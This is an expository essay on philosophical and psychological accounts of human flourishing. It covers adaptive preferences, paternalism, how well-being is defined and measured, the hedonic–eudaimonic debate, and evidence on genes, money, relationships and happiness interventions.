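Such cases are awkward for desire theorists, who have to say either that Jayamma was getting what was good for her or that she would have wanted something else if she had been better informed. Eudaemonists can say more directly that she had abilities she never got to use. They can also explain why her childhood matters. The dissertation *Justice for Children* defines autonomy as the ability to govern one's life by one's own capacities and "non-adapted preferences", and argues that respecting adults' autonomy is misguided if social arrangements have prevented many of them from developing autonomy as children.

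But the idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse, because an official who dislikes someone's choices can always say that the person has adapted. Some adaptation is also sensible. A man of forty who no longer wants to be a professional footballer has not suffered an injustice. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to assuming that disabled people who are satisfied with their lives must have lowered their expectations, because this takes for granted that disability has made their lives worse.

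Giving people a new option is usually better than guessing what they would want if they had it. The kiln owners could offer Jayamma training as a moulder and equal pay, and let her try the work for a month. If she still preferred carrying bricks, there would be much less reason to think she had merely resigned herself to it. This test is imperfect, since she might refuse out of fear or habit, but nobody has to overrule her.

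### Luck and blame

Critics worry that calling well-being a responsibility will lead people to blame the poor and the ill for their misfortunes. In Book III of the *Ethics*, Aristotle observes that nobody reproaches a man who is blind from birth or from disease or a blow, but everyone would blame a man who lost his sight through drinking. The same condition can therefore deserve pity in one person and blame in another, so an observer who knows only that a man is blind cannot tell whether he is at fault.

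Aristotle was less generous about people whose circumstances kept them from becoming virtuous. In the *Politics* he says that nobody can practise virtue while living the life of a manual labourer. He concluded that the best city would not make labourers citizens. He did not conclude that cities should change the conditions of labour so that workers could live well. Modern eudaemonists can use his observation that exhausting work leaves little room for development to argue for shorter hours and evening classes.

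In *Burdened Virtues* (2005), Lisa Tessman examines a kind of bad luck that Aristotle neglected, which is that oppression can damage a person's character as well as their prospects. Someone whose employers have humiliated her for years may become servile or bitter, and may later regret her character even though she wasn't to blame for it. Tessman also argues that the traits people need to resist oppression, which she calls burdened virtues, can be bad for them. A civil rights campaigner may need fierce anger and a readiness to sacrifice herself, which are admirable in her situation but make her lose friends and sleep. Burdened virtues are a problem for the view that virtuous people generally flourish, because they make her life worse even if her campaign succeeds.

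Norton says that when circumstances reduce a person's blame, the next step is to work out how far society is at fault. He criticises liberals who ignore the people Michael Oakeshott called *individuals manqués*. When the old certainties about belief, occupation and status broke down at the end of the Middle Ages, these people had to choose for themselves and could not. Norton thinks that liberals accepted this failure for the sake of freedom, but that society could have prevented it by giving these people what they needed in order to choose.

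But Norton also says that people must strive against obstacles, and that the struggle can strengthen their character. A patient with a chronic illness may find this helpful when she asks herself what she can still do. It sounds like blame when it comes from a visitor who does not know how tired she is, or from an insurer who would like to pay less. They could blame her fairly only if they knew which choices she had and how hard each would have been, and they seldom know this.

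People can be entitled to care even when they are to blame for needing it. Norton says that prisoners have a right to respectful treatment whatever their crimes, and in almost all cases to a chance of rehabilitation, because they still have potential worth. The man who went blind through drinking therefore has as good a claim to basic care as the man who was born blind.

### Paternalism and state perfectionism

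If the state is allowed to help people flourish, it may be tempted to force them to. Paternalism means interfering with people, without their consent, for their own good. State perfectionism means basing laws or policies on a view about which lives are good. The two often go together, as when a government bans gambling because it thinks gamblers waste their lives, but each can occur alone. A seat-belt law is paternalistic without relying on any theory of the good life, since almost every driver wants to survive. A subsidy for opera may be perfectionist, but it isn't paternalistic, because people remain free to choose other entertainment.

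The classic statement against paternalism is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which says that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for using power over them. Mill thought that people usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than the authorities do, and that they develop their faculties by making their own choices. He would allow someone to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river. But if the man knew the danger and still wanted to cross, Mill thought nobody should stop him.

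Evans explains why many modern philosophers also reject state perfectionism. Thomas Aquinas could derive the good life from a natural order that he and his readers believed God had made. Modern citizens share no such belief, so they have to decide for themselves how to live, and a state that promotes one way of life seems to restrict their freedom to choose another. Evans nevertheless defends a limited perfectionism. He finds it peculiar that political philosophers refuse to discuss the good life just when rich societies could free many people from drudgery.

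Most eudaemonists also oppose coercion because they believe flourishing has to be self-directed. A government cannot make people love music by forcing them to attend concerts. Norton cites company towns such as Pullman, Illinois, whose managers planned the residents' education, recreation and family life. He thinks this violated the residents' integrity because it took over choices they should have made. Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers can justify tyranny by claiming to know what people's true selves want. Norton accepts that this is a danger for theories that prescribe the same good life for everyone, but says his own theory avoids it by leaving people to identify their own ends.

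Oakeshott's objection is harder to answer, because it applies even to a state with good intentions. He argued that citizens cannot easily leave a state, so a state with a common purpose forces that purpose on them. Norton makes an exception for one purpose, giving everyone the opportunity to direct their own lives. He argues that leaving young people alone will not make them free, because without the education and experience that self-direction requires, they will conform to whatever their society expects.

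A flourishing life must be self-directed, so nobody can impose one, but this does not rule out all paternalism. Some coercion preserves self-direction, as a seat-belt law does when it saves a driver from a serious brain injury. Restrictions on addictive drugs may do the same. Coercion can also help create self-direction. A woman whose parents made her practise the piano at eight may be glad at thirty that she can play whatever she likes. If self-direction is only one part of a good life, a large gain in health may sometimes be worth a small loss of freedom.

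The case against more ambitious paternalism therefore depends mainly on what governments don't know and on how they might abuse their power. The belief that what is good for people differs from one person to the next strengthens this case considerably. Officials can be fairly sure that a child needs to learn to read and that a driver wants to survive the journey. They are much less able to judge whether a woman of twenty-five who did well in mathematics at the village school should become an engineer or run the ferry.

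## How flourishing is defined and measured in research

An official who wants to know whether a new school has helped its pupils live well must decide what living well is and then find a way to detect it. The American philosopher Owen Flanagan thinks philosophers and scientists should work on both problems together, and in *The Really Hard Problem* (2007) he named this joint study eudaimonics. Vranas, in a review of the book, quotes Flanagan's definition of eudaimonics as "empirical-normative inquiry into the nature, causes, and conditions of human flourishing". "Normative" here means concerned with what is good or what people ought to do, not with what is usual. Flanagan wants eudaimonics to draw on biology, psychology, anthropology and economics as well as on Western and Eastern philosophy.

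### Deriving "ought" from "is"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Suppose scientists find that people with close friends live longer. It does not follow that anyone ought to make friends unless we also assume that a longer life is worth having, which the scientists did not show. Critics think eudaimonics makes the same unexplained step on a larger scale.

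Flanagan replies that eudaimonics does not use deductive logic, so it does not involve deriving norms from facts. He adds that medicine and psychiatry already combine facts with norms. Cardiologists assume that a healthy heart is better than a diseased one, and nobody thinks this makes cardiology unscientific. In *One Enchanted Being*, Flanagan (2009) also compares ethics to engineering. Just as people who need to cross a river can learn to build a bridge, people who want to be happy can learn to work on their friendships and character. He accepts that "All ends are optional" but insists that some are better than others.

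Peterson (2009), in *A Hard Problem Indeed*, replies that the comparison with medicine seems easy only because hardly anyone disputes that cancer is bad. The difficulty is severe in subjects such as political science, where researchers try to describe and end up recommending. Research on flourishing is often more like political science than like cancer research. A cardiologist can tell a mountaineer how much climbing strains his heart, but she cannot determine from her medical training whether three more years in the mountains would be better for him than ten at sea level.

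Flanagan recommends dealing with disagreements about ends through wide reflective equilibrium, a method he takes from John Rawls. People begin with their general principles, their judgements about particular cases and whatever facts seem relevant, and adjust each in light of the others until they all fit together. Anger is a good test of the method because Aristotle thought a good person gets angry at the right things, while Buddhists generally regard anger as something to get rid of. If people who never get angry were found to stand up to bullies anyway, an Aristotelian would have less reason to defend anger. A Buddhist might have to reconsider if such people usually gave in, though neither finding would prove anything about how to live.

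This answers Hume's complaint, since facts can bear on values without entailing them, but it doesn't show that people who use the method will end up agreeing. Peterson finds Flanagan's account of the method vague, and points out that a science of ethics would have to let people reach common conclusions despite their differences, as Chinese, Indian and American physicists can. Vranas notes that Flanagan declines to discuss the possibility that two conceptions of flourishing have no common measure.

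Vranas also has trouble working out what Flanagan means by flourishing. At one point Flanagan says a meaningful life involves being moral, having true friends, and having chances to express one's talents and to work with people one trusts. Elsewhere he describes a life that matters as one that makes a lasting contribution. Vranas imagines a hermit who proves important mathematical conjectures and dies alone before someone finds her notes. She has made a lasting contribution without having any friends, so a researcher measuring flourishing would have to decide how to score her.

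### Joining philosophy and psychology

Prinzing argues in *How to Study Well-Being* that philosophers and psychologists have opposite faults. Philosophers test their theories against intuitions about imaginary cases, and the main theories have hardly changed since ancient Greece. Psychologists collect data and hope that a definition will emerge later. That approach worked for water because chemists could gather samples and find out what they had in common. But if psychologists studied people whom everyone regards as living well and found that all of them were very satisfied with their lives, it would still be reasonable to ask whether there is more to a good life than satisfaction.

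Prinzing proposes conceptual engineering, which means designing concepts for a purpose instead of analysing existing ones. Philosophers and psychologists would design a concept of well-being together, use it in research, and revise it based on their findings. A good concept would be normative, so that people could use it to judge how well someone is doing. It would be precise, and ordinary people could measure it at least roughly by thinking about their own lives. It would also refer to something people can change by their choices, because otherwise it would not help them make decisions. This last requirement fits Norton's view that living well is each person's task better than it fits Aristotle's view, in which living well also depends on things people can't control, such as Priam's loss of his sons.

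Brown and Potter (2024), in *Integrating the Philosophy and Psychology of Well-Being*, sort such proposals into three groups. Some put both disciplines inside one framework, as Prinzing does, some bring psychology into philosophy, and some bring philosophy into psychology. They doubt that the ordinary concept of well-being needs replacing, and would prefer researchers to build measures of particular aspects of it, such as well-being at work. These aspects matter because they affect how well people's lives go overall. Brown and Potter admit that in practice this may differ little from what Prinzing wants.

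They are more worried about researchers who skip the theory altogether. They describe an experiment in which Landy and colleagues (2020) had 15 research teams test the same hypotheses about moral judgements and happiness. The teams defined and measured happiness in very different ways. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams found statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

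Statistical analysis cannot determine what belongs in a measure. According to Brown and Potter, the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron criticize a widely used list of 20 emotions that psychologists chose by statistically analyzing English mood words. The list omits anxiety, stress and peace of mind, which someone who started by asking which feelings matter most in a life would probably have included.

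### What the questionnaires ask

Hedonic measures record pleasant and unpleasant feelings or satisfaction with life. The psychologist Ed Diener combined the two in 1984 under the name "subjective well-being". On his Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how far they agree with five statements, one of which is roughly that their life is close to their ideal. A strict hedonist such as Bentham would not count life satisfaction as well-being, because a judgement about one's life is not a pleasure. Brown and Potter give the example of someone who finds their work unpleasant most days but is satisfied with it because it is important.

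Carol Ryff, another American psychologist, thought such measures left out most of what the Greeks and later psychologists had meant by living well. In 1989 she published scales for six dimensions: self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, environmental mastery (coping with the demands of everyday life), purpose in life and personal growth. For autonomy, people say whether they judge themselves by their own standards or by other people's. For personal growth, they say whether they value experiences that challenge how they see themselves and the world.

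Alan Waterman based his questionnaire on Norton's idea of the daimon. It has 21 statements on topics such as self-discovery, effort and whether a person's activities express who they are. One is roughly that the person knows their potential and works to develop it whenever they can. Waterman defines eudaimonia as a subjective state, according to *Eudaimonia in the Contemporary Science of Subjective Well-Being*, and so keeps only the feeling that Norton described, not the condition of living in harmony with one's daimon. This lets researchers measure eudaimonia with a questionnaire, but it removes the part of Norton's theory that a person could be wrong about.

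Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, proposed in *Flourish* (2011) that well-being has five elements: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (PERMA). Julie Butler and Margaret Kern developed the PERMA-Profiler, which has three questions on each element. One question on engagement, for example, is about how often people become absorbed in what they are doing.

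In 2017 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a shorter and broader measure, which the Global Flourishing Study, a large international survey, has adopted. The measure has two questions on each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, mental and physical health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial and material stability. One question on character is roughly whether people do what is good even when it is difficult, and one on material stability is how often they worry about paying for ordinary living expenses.

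These measures differ in ways that would have mattered to Aristotle. Only VanderWeele's has a separate section on virtue. It also treats money and health as parts of flourishing or as things that secure it, while Ryff's six dimensions include neither. Nobody has found a neutral way to choose between such lists. Vittersø (2016), in *Handbook of Eudaimonic Well-Being*, cites a review that found a dozen conceptions of happiness in the ancient world alone, and one part of the handbook is titled "Against Eudaimonia". Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring well-being*, cite a review of 99 questionnaires that together covered 196 aspects of well-being, and calculate that there are more than two billion ways to choose five of those aspects.

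The choice also limits what researchers can discover. As Goodman and colleagues point out, if a measure of well-being includes accomplishment, researchers can't use it to test whether accomplishment leads to well-being. People who accomplish more would score higher partly by definition.

### Whether the two kinds of measure differ

In 2008 the psychologists Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued that the distinction between hedonic and eudaemonic well-being is of little use to science. Joshanloo (2016) notes that this criticism rests largely on strong correlations between the two kinds of measure.

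A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it, a researcher works out how far each person is above or below the average on each scale, in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are one person's two distances, then

*r* = the average of *z*₁ × *z*₂ over everyone in the sample

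If people who are far above average on one scale are equally far above average on the other, and likewise below, *r* is 1. If position on one scale gives no indication of position on the other, *r* is about 0. Random error in people's answers pulls the figure towards 0, so psychologists often estimate what it would be without the error:

corrected *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

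A scale's reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when its scores contain less random error. Psychologists can also estimate a factor, which is what several scales have in common, and correlate one factor with another.

Factors for hedonic and eudaemonic well-being correlate very strongly in several large studies. In 2016 David Disabato, Kashdan and colleagues compared them in 7,617 adults from 109 countries and found correlations above 0.90 in all seven world regions they examined. Longo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between positive feelings and positive functioning in more than 41,000 people.

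Goodman and colleagues then compared Diener's subjective well-being with PERMA in an online survey of 517 American adults and found a correlation of 0.98. Both models include pleasant feelings, but the correlation was still 0.95 when the researchers removed happiness and positive emotion from the analysis. Subjective well-being and PERMA also had almost the same relationship to each of 24 character strengths, such as gratitude and bravery. The researchers looked for groups of people who were doing well in one way and badly in the other, but found only people who scored low on everything (29 per cent), in the middle (52 per cent) or high (20 per cent). Kashdan concludes, in The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*, that there is a single kind of well-being with several distinct facets.

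The result depends partly on the method. In the analysis that produced 0.98, Goodman and colleagues assigned each scale to only one factor beforehand. This restriction can make the correlation between factors look higher than it is. Joshanloo used a method that lets every scale contribute to every factor, and found correlations between 0.36 and 0.60 among subjective, psychological and social well-being. Goodman and colleagues object that Joshanloo relied on this method alone.

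When Goodman and colleagues tried this analysis on their own data, the correlation fell to 0.85 and the scales formed different groups. Life satisfaction, happiness, other feelings and relationships formed one factor, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed a second. The researchers regard the two factors as redundant, and they distrusted the first version of the analysis because it contained a statistical anomaly. But dropping the happiness question removed the anomaly and left the grouping and the correlation almost unchanged. The second factor resembles a eudaemonist's idea of well-being, since it consists of doing things with absorption, for a purpose and with some success.

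Other researchers defend the distinction on different grounds. Prinzing reports that the sociologist Corey Keyes and the philosopher Julia Annas reanalysed existing data in 2009, using a better account of eudaimonia, and found that eudaimonic and hedonic well-being could be told apart. Richard Ryan and Veronika Huta, in *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, accept subjective well-being as one indicator of how people are doing, but argue that eudaemonic ideas lead to hypotheses about goals and ways of life that nobody would otherwise test. Kashdan's group replied to its critics in *Two traditions of happiness research not two distinct types of happiness* (2009), whose title states the group's position. Ryff and colleagues still discuss two varieties of well-being, each with its own philosophical origins, in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being* (2024).

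### What a correlation near 1 shows

If two factors correlate at 0.98, they share about 96 per cent of their variation (0.98 squared), so a person's position on one closely predicts their position on the other. This makes it hard to use the two totals to find out what flourishing causes that happiness does not. It does not show that the two things are identical. Distinct things can vary together almost perfectly, as the lengths of people's left and right legs do, and the difference between them can still matter.

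Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, makes a similar point with a baseball analogy. Suppose fans rate pitchers overall and also rate their fast balls, curve balls and knuckle balls, and the overall rating correlates at 0.98 with a combination of the other three. A coach who decided the separate ratings were redundant could only tell players to pitch well. Seligman says he never claimed that PERMA was a new type of well-being, only that it lists some of the elements. He grants that the list is incomplete, and mentions health, vitality and responsibility as other candidates.

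The individual facets also correlate much less strongly than the total scores. In Goodman's data, life satisfaction correlated at 0.69 with meaning and at only 0.38 with engagement. Correcting for the reliability of the scales raises these figures to about 0.75 and 0.52, still well below 1. Factors leave out such differences because they contain only what the scales have in common. Goodman and colleagues accept that the facets are distinct, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether to group them into types.

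Some of the agreement between scales may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Someone in a good mood may rate their marriage, work and sense of purpose highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. Seligman expects the correlations to fall if researchers also ask a person's spouse, boss and employees. Goodman and colleagues agree that this is worth trying, though the only study they know of that used other people's ratings found no evidence of separate types of well-being.

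A correlation is also a poor guide to unusual people. Philosophers are interested in cases where happiness and virtue diverge, such as the cruel but contented landlord or the campaigner who sacrifices her peace of mind to a just cause. A few such people in a sample of 517 would lower the correlation only slightly, but a theory of well-being would still have to account for them.

Seligman nevertheless writes that the 0.98 correlation confirms the economist Richard Layard's view that well-being is just happiness. He concedes too much, because even if happiness and virtue went together in everyone alive, we could still sensibly ask whether people were living well because they were happy, because they were virtuous, or both.

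### Whether genes can tell them apart

If questionnaires cannot separate hedonic from eudaemonic well-being, biological measures might. Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues reported in 2013 that they had done this with blood samples from 80 healthy adults. They examined 53 genes whose activity tends to change under long-term stress or adversity, when genes involved in inflammation become more active and genes involved in fighting viruses and making antibodies become less active. The participants also answered 14 questions about their well-being, three hedonic and eleven eudaemonic. People with higher hedonic scores showed more of the stress pattern after the researchers adjusted for eudaemonic scores, while people with higher eudaemonic scores showed less. Newspapers reported that a life of purpose was healthier than a life of pleasure.

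Nicholas Brown and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2014. There are 8,191 ways to divide 14 questions into two groups, and Brown's team ran the same analysis on each. In 69 per cent of cases, both groups of questions had a statistically significant relationship with the genes, although chance alone would produce this about one time in 400. Most of these divisions had nothing to do with any theory of well-being. The team then replaced the participants' answers with random numbers and still found many significant effects.

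The likely explanation is that the original analysis treated the 53 genes as independent evidence. Genes of this kind tend to become more or less active together, so counting each one separately overstates the amount of evidence. The hedonic and eudaemonic scores also correlated at 0.79, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a sample of 80.

Fredrickson and the geneticist Steven Cole disputed the reanalysis. In 2015 Fredrickson and colleagues published results from a further 122 adults, using a different statistical model, and again found less of the stress pattern in people with higher eudaemonic scores. Brown's team replied in 2016 that leaving out one participant could change the findings. Results this fragile give no good reason to think that the body responds differently to two kinds of happiness. Even a robust result would have shown only which kind is associated with less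 inflammation. That matters for health, but a person might reasonably accept some inflammation for a life they thought worth living.

### People's opinions of their own lives

All these questionnaires, hedonic and eudaemonic, record how people see their lives. That suits hedonic research, because people usually know better than anyone else whether they are lonely or in pain, and researchers have little choice but to ask them. But people can be wrong about whether they have eudaimonia in Aristotle's sense. Someone who thinks he is living well because he is rich and admired may be mistaken.

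Mistakes are especially likely on the dimensions eudaemonists care about most. Vranas mentions evidence that people believe they have improved at things that matter to them even when their performance has stayed the same. A scale for personal growth would record this belief as growth. Ryff's scales would give the landlord a good score, since he likes himself, runs his affairs competently, ignores other people's disapproval and has many friends. He might also do well on VanderWeele's questions about character, because a man who enjoys frightening his tenants may well believe he is teaching them responsibility.

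A questionnaire also measures well-being only at the time it is taken, whereas Aristotle thought that happiness required a complete life. Priam would have scored high before the Trojan War ruined him. Researchers can partly deal with this by following the same people for decades. They can also check self-reports against what people do and what others say about them, as Seligman and Goodman both recommend. If a woman says that she has grown more patient, for example, researchers can ask her children whether they agree.

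Other people's opinions can be wrong for the same reasons. The landlord's friends think he is great company. A researcher could interview his tenants instead and establish beyond doubt that he is cruel. But to decide whether this should lower his flourishing score, the researcher would need to know whether cruelty makes a person's own life worse, and more interviews wouldn't settle that.

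## What helps people to flourish, and what happens when happiness feels compulsory

Researchers can try to find out what makes people lonelier or more satisfied with their lives without settling what a good life is, but it is hard to tell causes from coincidences. In social prescribing, for example, British doctors refer patients to community activities such as gardening groups. According to *The impact of social prescribing on well-being outcomes in a nationwide analysis*, patients' life satisfaction rose by an average of 1.57 points between two surveys a few months apart, a benefit worth about £9 for every pound spent. But doctors tend to refer people who are at a low point, and many would recover anyway. The figures compare patients with their earlier selves, not with similar patients who weren't referred, so they cannot show how much of the rise was due to the activities.

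A randomised trial deals with this problem by using chance to decide who gets the help. If the trial is large enough, the two groups will start out much the same on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure, so any later difference probably comes from the help. Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers often convert the difference to a standardised effect size:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

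An effect of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to a little above the 60th percentile. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones.

### Genes

Nobody can randomly assign people their genes, so researchers study twins instead. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in well-being than fraternal twins, and both kinds grow up in equally similar conditions, genes probably explain the difference. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. The simplest estimate is

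heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the two correlations were 0.40 and 0.22, for example, heritability would be 0.36, or 36 per cent.

*Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components* (Bartels, 2015) found 30 twin and family studies, whose estimates of the heritability of well-being ranged from 0 to 64 per cent. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* gives the average for overall well-being as 36 per cent, and cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 twins from seven countries with an average of 40 per cent. No single figure is correct, because heritability varies with culture, age and the aspect of well-being measured.

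Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a population is explained by their genes. A heritability of 40 per cent therefore does not mean that 40 per cent of a person's happiness comes from their genes, or that 40 per cent of it cannot change. Poor eyesight is highly heritable, but glasses correct it. Heritability can also rise without any change in anyone's genes. If a country gave all its children an equally good upbringing, upbringing would explain less of the difference between them and genes would explain more.

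Some of the variation in happiness that genes do not explain is also outside people's control. *From happiness to meaning* repeats a well-known proposal that about 40 per cent of the differences in happiness come from intentional activities. The psychologist Sonja Lyubomirsky and her colleagues reached this figure by subtracting rough estimates for genes and circumstances from 100, so it includes luck and measurement error as well as anything people do on purpose. Even if the figure were correct, it would describe differences between people, not how much happier any one person could become by trying.

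### Money

Richer people tend to be somewhat happier. *Fairness, Trust, and Well-Being Among Young Adults* describes ten years of data on 4,942 American adults, whose well-being rose with income, though more slowly at higher incomes. But cheerful people may also find it easier to earn money, so comparing rich and poor people cannot show how much difference the money makes.

Lotteries come close to a randomised trial of wealth. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini compared Swedish players who had won large prizes with others who had the same chance of winning. Between 5 and 22 years later, the winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller. Money therefore seems to improve people's judgement of their lives more than their moods, and using only one of these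 measures would have been misleading.

Most lottery players in Sweden are not poor, so cash transfers are a better guide to what money does for people who lack necessities. In 2022 Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen combined 45 studies of cash transfers to poor people in low- and middle-income countries. After about two years on average, recipients scored around 0.10 standard deviations higher on measures of well-being and mental health. The effect was small but lasted, and these measures do not include everything money does for a family. For example, a mother who can now keep her daughter in school may feel no happier this year, even though her daughter has gained one of the conditions of a good life.

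### Relationships, work and childhood

Close relationships are the most consistent predictor of flourishing from adolescence to old age, according to *Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan*, a 2026 review. Part of this result comes from how flourishing is measured, because many of the questionnaires include questions about relationships. The largest recent survey has the same problem, but its effect there can be checked.

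*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 202,898 people in 22 countries, who answered VanderWeele's twelve questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Married people averaged 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. People with an employer averaged 7.20 and unemployed people who were looking for work 6.51. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* uses the same survey and finds larger gaps for life satisfaction alone. Married people averaged 7.12 and divorced people 6.42, while people with an employer averaged 6.89 and unemployed people 5.97. This suggests that the gaps don't arise only because two of the twelve questions are about relationships and two are about money worries.

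These gaps do not show that getting married or finding a job would make a particular person flourish. Happy people may find it easier to stay married, and depression can make people lose their jobs. The gaps also differ greatly between countries. Employed people scored 1.50 points higher than unemployed people in the United States but only 0.09 higher in Kenya, and in India and Tanzania single people scored higher than married people. VanderWeele and colleagues call these comparisons purely descriptive, although they think other long-term studies and experiments suggest that marriage and work do help.

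They say the same about religious services, where the gap was one of the widest in the survey. People who attended more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for people who never attended. Regular attenders also reported slightly more pain and suffering. Services may help people by giving them friends, a purpose or habits of generosity, all of which a eudaemonist would value. But people who are very ill or depressed may also stop going.

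The survey also asked about childhood. After adjustment for other childhood circumstances, people who remembered being abused scored 0.34 points lower as adults, and people whose families had found it very difficult to get by scored 0.27 lower than people whose families had managed. Those who remembered excellent health scored 0.46 higher than those who remembered good health. Unhappy adults may remember their childhoods as worse than they were, but VanderWeele and colleagues argue that this bias would have to be strong to fully explain these differences. Adults who remembered being abused were more likely to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers, but they scored lower on showing love and care for other people. Without knowing why, researchers cannot say whether these people had developed more virtue or less.

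Following the same people over several years should help to show the order in which things happen. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study has added mainland China and completed two more rounds. About 62 per cent of the original participants took part in the second round and 54 per cent in the third, but in Hong Kong only 13 per cent remained by the third. People who dropped out before the second round were younger and less educated on average, though their flourishing scores were only 0.10 points lower. Later findings will therefore be more reliable for countries such as China and Sweden, where most people stayed in the study.

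### Where meaning and wealth come apart

Indonesia had the highest average in the Global Flourishing Study, at 8.10, and Japan had the lowest, at 5.89. The United States averaged 7.11 and the United Kingdom 6.79. Richer countries generally did better on financial security and on how people rated their lives overall, but often worse on meaning, relationships and helping others. In Sweden, people worried little about money but scored low on purpose and hope compared with their other results. In Kenya, purpose was among the best results, while employment and personal finances were among the worst.

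VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that the decline of religion in rich countries may explain much of the pattern, but admit that they cannot settle this with their data. They do not claim that economic growth makes life less meaningful. Some of the differences may also come from translation, or from how people in different cultures use a ten-point scale. The researchers considered whether Japanese participants simply prefer answers near the middle, but Japan also did badly on yes-or-no questions.

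The results of an earlier survey of 1.2 million people are more complicated. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* ranks 162 countries by flourishing and by people's answers to a single question about where their lives stand on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. Indonesia came 10th for flourishing but 89th on the ladder, and Uzbekistan came 5th and 59th. However, New Zealand, Ireland and Australia took the top three places for flourishing, with scores for purpose about the same as Indonesia's, although Australia came only 16th out of 22 in the Global Flourishing Study.

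The rankings depend too much on the questions asked to show that people in one country live better than people in another. But both surveys include countries where people have little money and still find their lives worthwhile, which is evidence against judging a country's progress by income alone. Poverty may still do harm, because with more money people in the poorer countries might be healthier and find their lives just as meaningful.

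### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Self-determination theory, developed by the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, offers an explanation of why work and relationships matter so much. It holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is acting for reasons one endorses, competence is being able to do things effectively, and relatedness is caring about other people and having them care in return. Autonomy in this sense is different from independence. A woman who looks after her father because she wants to is acting autonomously, even if she has given up a lot of freedom to do it. If her brother helps only because his relatives would shame him otherwise, he is not acting autonomously.

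Self-determination theory is close to eudaemonism because it says that autonomy, competence and relatedness matter to everyone, including people who do not care about them. A desire theorist might expect autonomy to do little for someone who does not want it. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested the theory's claim with 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, people whose needs were better met reported greater well-being, and the pattern was much the same for people who said they did not particularly want these things. But people who are doing well for other reasons may also feel freer and more capable, so a survey cannot show that meeting the needs caused the well-being.

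Meta-analyses support the theory, though they find smaller effects in interventions than in surveys. Anja Van den Broeck and colleagues combined 119 samples of workers in 2016 and found that those with more autonomy, competence and relatedness generally reported greater well-being. In 2021 Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues combined 73 studies of health programmes based on the theory, in which staff might, for example, offer patients choices and explain the reasons for advice instead of giving orders. These programmes produced small improvements in psychological health. The intervention studies are better evidence than surveys, but they don't show how much difference greater autonomy would make over a whole working life.

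### How much deliberate effort achieves

Psychologists have also tested programmes in which people try to become happier, for instance by writing down what they are grateful for. *From happiness to meaning* cites a meta-analysis in which such programmes raised well-being by 0.29 standard deviations and reduced depression by 0.31. British scores in the Global Flourishing Study had a standard deviation of 1.68 points, so an effect of 0.29 would be about half a point on that scale, roughly the gap between married and divorced people. That seems a large effect for a few weeks of exercises.

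The usual figures are probably too high. Small trials often give unusually large effects by chance, and journals have tended to publish the successes. Researchers who measure several outcomes can also report only the one that worked. Preregistration makes this harder, because researchers write down their analysis plans before they see the data.

In a 2023 review, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn looked for experiments that met this stricter standard and tested the five strategies journalists recommended most often: expressing gratitude, being more sociable, exercising, meditating and spending time in nature. They found only 57 preregistered experiments with enough participants, and concluded that some of the five strategies lacked a strong scientific foundation. In a wider review the following year, they found little support for performing random acts of kindness and better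 support for being more sociable. They also found strong evidence that giving money to people in need makes the recipients happier.

The other strategies may still work, even though they lack good tests. *Collective resonance* cites a review of 120 studies in which physical activity improved well-being by 0.21 standard deviations, with clearer benefits in the randomised trials. Few of these trials were preregistered, but that is not a good enough reason to give up physical activity.

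The trials are also a poor test of what Aristotle recommended. Most last for weeks and measure mood or satisfaction, whereas he thought that people become generous or brave through years of practice. No trial has randomly assigned people to practise generosity for a decade. Even if gratitude exercises do little for most people, a lifelong effort to be a good friend may do a great deal.

### What people can be obliged to do

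The evidence suggests that most people can do something to improve their lives, but that the results also depend on their genes, their childhoods and whether jobs are available nearby. Some people could therefore not fulfil a duty to be happy, or to reach a certain level of flourishing, however hard they tried, and if "ought" implies "can", they have no such duty.

Suppose two colleagues take the same course on well-being and work equally hard at it. One starts out cheerful and becomes slightly more so. The other also improves a little but is still less cheerful at the end than her colleague was at the start. It would be absurd to say that only the first has done her duty. If they have a duty here at all, it must be to make a reasonable effort, for example by keeping up their friendships or looking for work that suits them.

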